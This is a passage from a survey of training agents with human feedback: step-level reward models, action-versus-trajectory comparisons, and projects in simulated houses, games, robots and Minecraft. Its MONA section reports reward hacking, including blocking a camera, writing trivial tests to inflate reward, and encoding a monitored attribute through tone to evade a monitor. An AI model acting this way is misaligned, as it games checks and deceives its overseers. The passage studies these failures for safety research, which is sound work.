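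The steps also required little guessing from the labellers. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the estimate for step t as

p_t = PRM([q, x₁, …, x_{t−1}], x_t)

where q is the question, the x's are the steps, and PRM is the process reward model. Nothing after x_t appears in the formula. An action value, by contrast, averages over everything that might follow the action.

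A step can be correct without bringing the solution any closer. The researchers told labellers to mark a step "positive" only if it was correct and also made progress, which does require some looking ahead. In an early phase, solutions were built one labelled step at a time, and many got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made almost no progress. Yet the reward model was best at choosing solutions when the researchers counted neutral steps as correct. Ranking finished solutions therefore didn't depend on judging whether each step made progress, though an agent that has to find its own way to a solution would still need that judgment.

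### Step labels since 2023

Researchers soon looked for cheaper labels. According to Zhang, Math-Shepherd has a model continue from each step several times and labels the step correct if enough continuations reach the right answer. This removes the human labeller, but the label now estimates the action's value for that model rather than whether the step is correct. A correct step gets a bad label if it begins a method the model can't finish, while a slip that the model usually repairs gets a good one.

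Other methods come closer to checking the step itself. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro sees the correct final answer while it labels each step, and a smaller model learns to reproduce its labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a model to judge proofs written in ordinary language, using labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports a 2024 finding that step-level reward models generalised poorly to harder problems and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. These models can also reward padding when their step scores are added up. A solution with three steps scored 0.9 and a mistake scored 0.1 totals 2.8, and adding ten trivial steps scored 0.9 each would raise the total to 11.8. Zhang describes a 2025 method, PURE, that uses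 the lowest future step score instead of the sum, so padding can't make up for the mistake.

Step labels are useful in mathematics, but developers have trained strong mathematical reasoning without them. Zhang points to DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that learned from whether its final answers were right, with every token in an answer getting the same credit.

Outside mathematics, a step is often harder to check. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it isn't clear-cut whether a single action by an agent is correct, so developers have to estimate this from the outcome. Of the 42 credit-assignment methods that Zhang examined in detail, 32 try to handle steps that nobody can check directly.

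### Fewer comparisons, if the rater can see ahead

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a statistical reason to ask about single actions anyway. They study how many comparisons a developer must collect in advance to find a good policy. For comparisons of whole trajectories, their upper limit on this number contains the same factor as the proof by Wang, Liu and Jin. The factor grows steeply with the possible difference in returns, and is about 485 million if returns can differ by 10 points.

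For two actions in the same state, the factor depends on how far their advantages can differ, which is often much less than the task's total reward. Suppose the worst single mistake in a task worth 10 points loses only 1 point, because the agent can recover. The factor is then about 26. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a very large advantage gap would mean that even the best policy could hardly recover from one wrong action. That may be the case on a cliff path, but a wrong turn in a city usually adds only a few minutes.

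Single actions are also easier to cover with data than whole trajectories. Suppose a task has ten choices between left and right, left is always correct, and the recorded agent tossed a coin each time. About half the recorded choices at each step are correct, but only about one run in 1,024 gets all ten right. Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of each step isn't enough for learning from trajectory comparisons, even if every step has its own reward. Their method for learning from action comparisons mainly needs data on the states the best policy visits, including both the actions that policy takes there and the alternatives.

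The learning procedure is simpler too. The developer fits an advantage function to the comparisons, then has the agent take the highest-scoring action in each state. This requires no planning ahead or knowledge of how the environment works. The raters don't need to see either action carried out, so nobody has to reset a robot between two attempts.

The crucial assumption is about the rater:

P(a₁ preferred to a₀ in state s) = Φ(Q*(s, a₁) − Q*(s, a₀))

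Φ is an increasing function such as the logistic function, and Q* is the value of an action if everything afterwards goes as well as possible. Raters may make random mistakes, but on average they must already know what the best play would be worth. The method needs less data because it relies on this knowledge. If raters consistently underestimate an action, the agent will too, and it can't discover the error by planning because the method never learns a separate reward function.

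Small advantages also have the drawback that they take many votes to detect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two actions differ by 1 point, raters choose the better one 73% of the time, and about 19 votes are enough to distinguish this from an even split at two standard errors. If the actions differ by 0.01 points, as two motor commands lasting a twentieth of a second might, raters choose the better one 50.25% of the time, and the same test takes about 160,000 votes.

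Zhan and colleagues deal with this by assuming that near-ties are rare. If the best action always beats the others by some minimum margin, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable loss in return, instead of the usual 1/ε². But the number also grows as the inverse square of the margin. Action comparisons therefore look most attractive when a mistake lowers the return enough for raters to notice but not so much that the agent can't recover.

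### Are single states easy to compare?

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, add a practical claim. They say that comparisons at a single state can be easy to collect, since a rater might look at one frame of a video game instead of a full video, and that they give a richer training signal. Their algorithm, DFA, uses such comparisons without a reward model. It predicts that a rater will prefer action a to action b with probability

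π(a | s)^α / (π(a | s)^α + π(b | s)^α)

and adjusts the policy π to make the raters' actual choices more likely. Here α is a setting chosen by the developer. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, a smaller α makes the fitted policy favour the better action more strongly, much as a weaker drift penalty does in chatbot training. Again, the guarantee requires raters to judge actions by their value under the best future behaviour, with a bonus for keeping that behaviour varied.

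The experiments don't test whether people find these comparisons easy. In six simulated control tasks, DFA made its own comparisons from action values it had learned from the task's rewards. In a grid world, simulated annotators compared whole trajectories, and up to 500 of them voted on each pair in the main results. Khorasani and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work. Christiano and colleagues had earlier observed that raters took nearly as long to compare two frames as two short clips, which is a reason to doubt that a single frame saves much effort.

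### A safety argument for looking one step ahead

An agent that maximises reward over many steps may find a plan that its designers would reject if they understood it. Getting a high reward in such an unwanted way is called *reward hacking*. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent it when the hack takes several steps, even if nobody can recognise it. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each state, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

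immediate reward + approval

Like TAMER, MONA ignores the rewards of later actions, but it does so for safety. Its approval is an overseer's forecast of how much an action will help later, made without seeing what the action leads to.

In one of the three test environments, an agent in a grid world earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent is supposed to deliver one box, but it can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. Suppose the intended plan takes 10 steps and the hack takes 25. Their returns are 0.90 and 1.75, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours blocking the camera. Under MONA, the push that blocks the camera gets no credit for the points that follow. The overseer doesn't need to recognise the trick to withhold approval, as long as the push doesn't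 look useful.

The other two environments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for valid tests and another for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write valid but very simple tests. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on thorough tests it hadn't seen. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

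In the last environment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, which a monitor penalised, and then decide from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow did only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey nationality through tone. Its summary for a Welsh applicant described her finances favourably, while the one for an otherwise identical English applicant stressed how little money she had left over. The model trained with MONA didn't use nationality, and scored about as well as possible without it.

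In each environment, both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from how far ahead each method optimized. But the researchers designed the tasks to contain a hack, and language models gave the feedback in the two language tasks. The experiments support the argument about incentives without showing that human overseers can give good enough approval for long, realistic tasks.

### What the agent loses

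MONA relies on the overseer's foresight instead of the agent's experience. In the earlier choice between actions A and B, an overseer who underrates the state A leads to will approve of B, and the agent will give up 7 points each time. An agent trained in the ordinary way could try A and learn its value.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the camera environment by adding random errors to an ideal approval function. The larger the errors, the less reliably the one-step agent completed the task. Letting the agent optimise over more steps restored good performance, but too many steps brought the hack back. Even with large errors, an intermediate number of steps gave good results without the hack. The researchers could identify that number because they knew what the hack looked like, but a developer worried about an unknown hack would find it harder to choose the number of steps.

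Good overseers will also miss brilliant actions. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, top players first took it for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They proposed MONA mainly for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

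Showing the overseer what happened next would improve the forecasts, but it can remove the protection. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried having a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and based approval of the summary on that decision. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the copy to the rewarded decision. This is a problem for methods such as RLHS, which simulate outcomes for the rater. Farquhar and colleagues argue for combining foresight with other protections against single-step hacks.

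MONA alone doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. If a chatbot can win approval immediately by lying about a television, it doesn't need a longer plan, though feedback given in hindsight can expose the lie. MONA also removes only the training incentive for multi-step hacks, so a model might still pursue one for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that an overseer can evaluate accurately, but for very capable agents even a short step may do a lot of harm.

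### When one action can be judged

A person can usually judge a single action if five conditions hold. The examples below each concern only the condition in their row.

| Condition | Met | Not met |
|---|---|---|
| Both options start from the same state | Two possible next lines for the same unfinished solution | Two clips of a robot, one starting with the glass already tipped |
| The rater can see or check the effect | A line of algebra | The torque at a robot's joint |
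| The effect comes soon | A chess move that gives checkmate | Move 37 |
| The rater knows how any partners will behave | Entering a doorway while a traffic light holds the other robot back | Entering while the other robot is still learning when to go |
| The rater is an expert | An accountant judging how an agent reconciles sales files | Anyone judging motor commands for a movement that nobody knows how to control |

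One missing condition can be enough to make the judgment wrong. The experts watching Move 37 were among the best players in the world, could see the whole board, and could compare the move with any alternative from the same position, but its benefit came too late for them to foresee. Developers can sometimes supply the missing condition with a snapshot that restores the starting state, a rubric that passes on an expert's knowledge, or a simulation that shows a delayed effect. However, a simulation brings back the risk that MONA tries to avoid.

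The conditions apply to individual actions, so a task can contain some actions that people can judge and many that they can't. Most clicks in a 300-step computer task make sense only once you know what follows. But if the agent is about to delete the only copy of a customer's records without permission, a rater who can see the file and knows there is no backup can judge the deletion without predicting the remaining steps. Developers could ask people to judge actions like this and use outcomes to assign credit for the routine clicks.

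## What human feedback has trained in simulated worlds, games and robots

Developers have used human feedback to train agents that tidy a simulated house, cross a game map and make espresso. They have had people mark moments on a recording, compare whole runs, or take over the controls and show the agent what to do. They have rarely asked people which of two single actions was better.

### Marking moments in a simulated house

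*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an experiment in DeepMind's Playhouse, a simulated 3D house with two players. One player, the *setter*, makes requests or asks questions, such as "Lift boat in pantry" or "Where is the pink ball?" The other, the *solver*, responds. The Interactive Agents Team first recorded people playing both roles and trained an agent to imitate the solvers. People then played as setters with this agent for five minutes at a time. In some episodes, a second person watched from the agent's viewpoint, took over when it was clearly failing, finished the task and handed back control.

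Raters then watched recordings, scrolling back and forth, and clicked on moments when the solver made progress or went wrong. If the request was to put an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom, they gave a positive mark for picking up the duck or entering the bedroom, and a negative mark for picking up something else or knocking objects over. They also marked what the solver said. A relevant question, such as which of two balls the setter meant, counted as progress.

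Raters made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, an average of 14 per episode. The episodes add up to about 30,000 hours of play, and usually only one person rated each episode.

The team turned these marks into comparisons between two moments in the same episode. Suppose a rater gives only two marks, a positive one when the agent picks up the duck at 20 seconds and a negative one when it enters the wrong room at 30 seconds. A reward model assigns a utility U to everything that has happened up to a given moment. It learns from pairs of moments as follows.

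| Earlier moment | Later moment | Marks in between | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 25 seconds | One positive | The later moment should score higher |
| 25 seconds | 35 seconds | One negative | The earlier moment should score higher |
| 35 seconds | 40 seconds | None | The two scores should be close |
| 10 seconds | 35 seconds | One of each | Nothing: training skips this pair |

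When all the marks in between are positive, the loss is the usual Bradley-Terry one, −ln σ(U(later) − U(earlier)). The agent's reward at each step is then the change in utility:

r_t = U(x_{t+1}) − U(x_t)

As in Lin's experiments with ranked states, rewarding only the change in score makes it harder for an agent to gain reward by repeating a cycle of actions. An agent that picks up the duck and then drops it should lose the reward it gained.

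This protection is weaker than it looks, because the utility depends on the whole history and doesn't have to return to its old value when the scene returns to its earlier state. Training also skips pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them, so it never directly compares the moment before the agent picked up the duck with the moment after it dropped it.

The Interactive Agents Team also trained a model to predict the marks themselves and used its predictions as rewards. This improved on imitation but worked significantly worse than comparing moments. In Pref-GUIDE, which used live ratings, comparisons were also mostly more useful than the raw ratings they came from.

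The comparisons weren't enough on their own, so in a third of the training examples the team replaced the setter's request or the solver's words with those from another episode, to teach the reward model to recognise behaviour that didn't fit the request. The reward model also started from the imitation agent's weights and kept learning to imitate people while it learned from the marks.

### What the marks taught the agent

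The team trained the new agent with imitation and reinforcement learning. In live tests, people made an average of 3.5 requests per five-minute episode and then reported whether the interaction had succeeded. The agent's success rate was 89%. The paper gives this as 93% of the human rate in some places and 92% in others, which implies that humans succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent did significantly better than one trained only by imitation and finished tasks sooner.

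A harder test used 162 situations from episodes in which setters had tried to challenge the agent. Each agent continued from each situation ten times, and people judged the results. The agent trained on marks beat both the imitation agent and a second imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters.

The team also trained an agent with hand-written rewards for six simple tasks, such as counting objects or placing one next to another. The agent did well on those tasks but poorly on the requests people made. This is good evidence for using human judgment in the Playhouse, since rewards a program could check didn't cover what people wanted.

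The gains were larger for movement than for conversation, possibly because the agent practised with recorded setters, who couldn't answer its questions. The team then replaced the recordings with a second agent trained to imitate setters. Solvers trained this way did as well as those trained with recordings in live tests and on a set of easier situations, but significantly worse on the 162 hard ones. A partner that can respond is therefore not enough if it doesn't also make the difficult requests that people make.

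The team repeated the whole cycle for one task, building towers. It collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, trained a new agent on the resulting marks, then collected another 66,000 episodes with that agent and trained a second one. The second agent scored higher than people on this task. Fresh feedback can therefore keep improving an agent, but this took 121,000 episodes for one kind of request.

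Raters may also have paid too little attention to long-term consequences, even though they could scroll forward to see what a step had led to. The Interactive Agents Team suspects that they may have concentrated on local progress, which is easier to judge. The method also gives every mark the same importance. Suppose a setter asks for a ball at the bottom of a full box. The agent has to take other objects out first, and if raters have often marked that as a mistake, it may hesitate to do so.

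### A team game without the team

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, applied the training method used for chatbots to an agent in Bleeding Edge, an Xbox game for two teams of four. The task covered about the first ten seconds of a match. One character starts at one of four points on an island and has to reach a specified jump pad, one of three that launch players towards the main battlefield. The researchers chose the target pad in advance, so the agent didn't have to consider anyone else, whereas in a real match the best pad may depend on where the opponents are.

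The agent saw only the screen and acted through a game controller's buttons and joysticks. After learning to imitate 9,875 hours of human play, it reached one of the three jump pads 56% of the time. Training on 300 selected runs, 100 for each jump pad, raised this to 89%. The agent still used all three, and it then had to learn from preferences which one to choose.

Jelley and colleagues generated these preferences with a program. It ranked runs that reached the chosen jump pad above runs that reached another, and those above runs that reached none. Within each group, it ranked shorter runs higher. With about 100 comparisons, a reward model built on the agent's own internal representations matched the program's rankings more than 90% of the time on new runs. The researchers estimate a person could make that many comparisons in under an hour. They also tested reward models trained on up to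 500,000 comparisons, and more data generally led to better agents.

The reward model gave each run one score, and the algorithm made every action in a high-scoring run more likely, so nobody had to judge individual actions. This ignores credit assignment, but it is reasonable when runs last ten seconds and the preference is about where they end.

The agent learned to reach the left jump pad consistently after 9,600 practice runs, or about a day of play. The right jump pad looked equally easy, but without an extra stage of training the agent reached it only about 40% of the time. This was because the agent rarely tried going right when it started on the right-hand side. Only 1% of its successful runs to the right jump pad had begun there, so in half of all episodes there was almost no good behaviour to reinforce. The preferences weren't at fault, since a program generated them from the exact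 location where each run ended.

Jelley and colleagues solved this by having the agent imitate the 20% of its earlier runs that the reward model scored highest, then continuing with reinforcement learning. With this extra stage, the agent learned to go right within the same training budget.

The uneven starting points may also have skewed some of the reward models. Of the successful runs to the right jump pad, 84% began at the same point. Reward models that used random image features instead of the agent's own became less accurate as they received more of these comparisons, and eventually matched the program's choices only about 20% of the time. The researchers suggest that these models learned to favour short runs from that starting point instead of runs that ended at the right jump pad. If so, comparing attempts that started in different states caused errors even with a perfectly consistent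 rater.

### Copying one preference to every step

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) trains a robot's *diffusion policy* directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and refines them over several rounds into a short series of movements. RoDiF's derivation starts with two actions in the same state and assumes that people prefer the one with the greater advantage. But Vatsa and colleagues consider labelling every control step too laborious, so they use preferences between whole runs.

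They do this by copying the preference for a run to each of its steps. If the first run is the preferred one, training treats its action at every step t as probably better than the second run's action at the same step:

P(first action better at step t) = σ(Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s′_t, a′_t))

One preference between two 100-step runs therefore becomes 100 comparisons of actions. This makes two doubtful assumptions. The first is that each step of the better run is likely to be better than the matching step of the other run. If a robot carries a cup perfectly for 99 steps and drops it on the last, all 99 good steps count as worse than those of a clumsier robot that kept hold of the cup. The second is that matching steps are comparable. By step 50, one robot may be holding the cup while the other is still reaching for it. The state's value cancels out of the comparison when both actions start from the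 same state, but it may not cancel when the states differ.

Mistakes of the first kind can average out over many pairs, because a useful movement appears in good and bad runs alike. The assumption is also more reasonable when a preference concerns the style of a whole run than when one mistake decides the outcome. Vatsa and colleagues tested preferences about the style of a whole run, such as passing obstacles on the left. They paired each run that showed the preferred behaviour with each run that didn't, then reversed some of the labels to imitate human error.

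The table shows how often the robot behaved in the preferred way in five simulated tasks.

| Preferred behaviour | Before training | Correct labels | 30% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass obstacles on the left | 20% | 88% | 84% |
| Push blocks to their targets in the chosen way | 20% | 68% | 66% |
| Sort the red block before the blue one | 23% | 38% | 33% |
| Push a hollow box from the inside | 82% | 90% | 86% |
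| Stack red, then blue, then green | 26% | 52% | 41% |

The method tolerates wrong labels because the developer estimates how many may be wrong, and training looks for a policy that satisfies the rest. In the first two tasks, however, the researchers adjusted this estimate to match the number of labels they had reversed. A developer with real raters wouldn't know that number. Real mistakes may also follow a pattern. If raters regularly prefer a fast movement that later causes a spill, the method may discard the few correct labels because they conflict with the majority.

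Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a reward model on 350 human comparisons of runs by a simulated robot, which had to drive around obstacles to a goal. Both runs in each pair had the same start, goal and obstacles. People chose a run from each pair and selected reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and the reward model learned to predict both. The robot's reward combined this model's score with a hand-written reward for reaching the goal safely.

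Success rose from 67.5% with the hand-written reward alone to 77.5% when human preferences were added, though in only four test scenes. The hand-written reward already covered where the robot should go, so people's preferences were about how it should get there, which is easier to judge from a complete path than from a single movement.

### Taking over the controls

Many developers now start with a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. When the robot goes wrong, a person can take over and steer it by remote control. This correction resembles a comparison of two actions in the same state, because the person starts from where the robot is and does something they think is better. But they don't have to score the robot's movement, and nobody has to reset the scene. The developer doesn't learn what would have happened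 if the robot had continued, and the person often takes over to prevent that outcome, for example to stop the robot dropping something.

A few corrections can be useful if the robot can learn a general lesson from them. In *OopsieRecover* (2026), people gave five to eight corrections per task and described in words what the robot should have done. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, then generated possible explanations of what each correction was meant to fix. On real robots, average task progress was 61.0%, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method, and the corrections also helped with new objects and scenes. Progress is a more lenient measure than success because a robot can get partial credit for an unfinished task.

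People correct some parts of a movement more consistently than others. Someone helping a robot insert a plug may always lower it to the same height but approach from different directions. *BEE* (2026) trains a model to predict the correction a person would make and how consistent people are about each part of it. Free experimentation would be impractical on a real robot, so during reinforcement learning the robot has to stay close to the human correction where people are consistent, but can experiment where they vary. On real-world tasks, the method averaged 91.2%, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two competing methods, and it needed the fewest interventions.

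In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence combined human corrections with a judgment of whether each attempt succeeded. They argue that corrections alone are unlikely to be enough because taking over disrupts the task, even experts intervene inconsistently, and something as subtle as overall speed is hard to correct. Their method, RECAP, therefore also learns from the robot's own attempts, including failures.

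The robot receives 50 joint commands a second, so a 200-second attempt to make an espresso involves 10,000 commands. A person gives the whole attempt a single label, either success or failure. A value network learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until success, treating failed attempts as very long ones. It then estimates the advantage of each stretch of movement from how much its prediction changes over that stretch.

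Suppose the network predicts that the espresso is 2,000 steps away, and 50 steps later it predicts 1,900. The robot has taken 50 steps and come 100 steps closer, so the advantage is +50. If it instead fumbles the cup and the prediction rises to 2,100, the advantage is −150. RECAP labels actions "positive" if their advantage is above a threshold set for the task and "negative" otherwise. The robot model learns to produce either kind on request, and in use, developers request positive ones. RECAP always labels human corrections positive, which Amin and colleagues acknowledge is reasonable only if the expert's actions are always good.

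RECAP more than doubled successful attempts per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on two of the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These results are impressive for human feedback in the broad sense, but preferences contributed little to them. The final robots had learned from demonstrations, corrections and their own attempts, so the overall improvement doesn't show how much the corrections contributed.

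Some developers fully automate the step-by-step judgments. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot model that describes its next subtask in words before it moves. A separate network, trained on recordings that people had captioned, scores how well the words match the scene and the movement. The highest- and lowest-scoring outputs then form a preference pair. People don't have to label every intermediate step, but the preferences are only as accurate as the network's scores.

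### Building a house with someone else

Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks, has been used to test several kinds of human feedback. The 2021 BASALT contest described four tasks in ordinary language and let teams train agents in any way they liked. According to the *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the three winning teams used very different methods and performed about equally well overall, but were strong on different tasks. The contest therefore didn't show which kind of feedback was best, and it attracted fewer entrants than the organisers had hoped. The 2022 contest focused on fine-tuning existing models with human feedback. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) explains that people judged the finished agents and the organisers turned their judgments into ratings. That contest therefore measured success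 by human judgment, whatever signal an agent had learned from.

In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), an AI assistant helps a person build a house in a Minecraft-like world. Only the person can see the plan, so the assistant has to use the person's actions to work out which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans they are following. For example, if the assistant builds the walls too high and the person breaks one block, it should remove the rest of that row.

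The researchers decided against testing RLHF for two reasons. First, standard RLHF models only one agent, while here a person acts in the same world. Second, the equivalent of comparing two chatbot replies would be comparing two individual actions by the assistant, and more than half of its actions are usually movements. Laidlaw and colleagues say it is unclear how a rater should judge whether moving left is more useful than moving up. Either could be right, depending on what the assistant does when it arrives and where the person goes next.

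The building task is treated as an *assistance game*, in which the person and the assistant share a reward but only the person knows the goal. During training, a program with access to the plan adds a point for each correct change to a block and subtracts one for each incorrect change. Movement earns no points directly and is valuable only for the building it leads to.

Even with this exact reward, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, could hardly train an assistant to help. An assistant that doesn't know the plan sometimes loses a point for a sensible guess, and the shared reward also changes with the other player's actions. The assistant first learned that placing or breaking blocks tends to lose points, so it did almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could encourage an assistant to stop the person from acting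 so that it can do the work itself.

Their algorithm separates predicting the plan from choosing actions. One network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. With the same simulated partner, the assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO.

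To develop the simulated partner, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of which included a human assistant. A model that only imitated these people built too slowly, finishing 41% of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. Models trained only to maximise the reward finished nearly everything in five minutes and predicted people's actions badly. Combining imitation with planning produced a more realistic partner, which finished 75% in ten minutes.

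Real participants then built the same house alone and with different assistants. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with it than alone. The study shows that an assistant can learn useful single actions without anyone rating them, as long as a program can check the result and the assistant can practice with a realistic partner. It didn't test an RLHF assistant, so it doesn't show how RLHF would have done.

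### Which problems better judgment would solve

These projects used substitutes for action preferences for different reasons.

| Project | What people supplied | How training valued single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Playhouse | Play to imitate, takeovers and marks on recordings | Change in learned utility |
| Bleeding Edge | Recorded play to imitate | Each step shared the score of its run |
| RoDiF | No separate ratings: researchers sorted runs by behaviour | Each step shared the preference for its run |
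| RECAP | Demonstrations, corrections and success labels | Change in predicted time to success |
| AssistanceZero | Recorded building sessions | Points for correct blocks, with planning ahead |

Imitating people gives an agent enough skill to produce behaviour worth judging, but the agent also picks up their bad habits. Corrections show it a better action without anyone having to score the bad one, but they require an available expert. A checkable reward can score millions of steps with almost no effort, but the scripted rewards in the Playhouse did not cover most of what people asked for.

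If a rater could judge every action perfectly, some of the difficulties would disappear. The rater would know whether the Minecraft assistant should move left or up, and the Playhouse agent wouldn't learn to avoid a necessary step that looked like a mistake. Developers of robot policies wouldn't have to assume that every step of a better run was better.

Other difficulties would remain. A single espresso attempt involves 10,000 commands, far too many to label. A real robot would need supervision while it experimented, because judging an attempt correctly afterwards doesn't undo damage such as a broken cup. The Playhouse agent would need a partner who could answer its questions. In Bleeding Edge, the preferences were already free of mistakes, but the agent failed to learn the route to the right until it had produced enough good runs to learn from.
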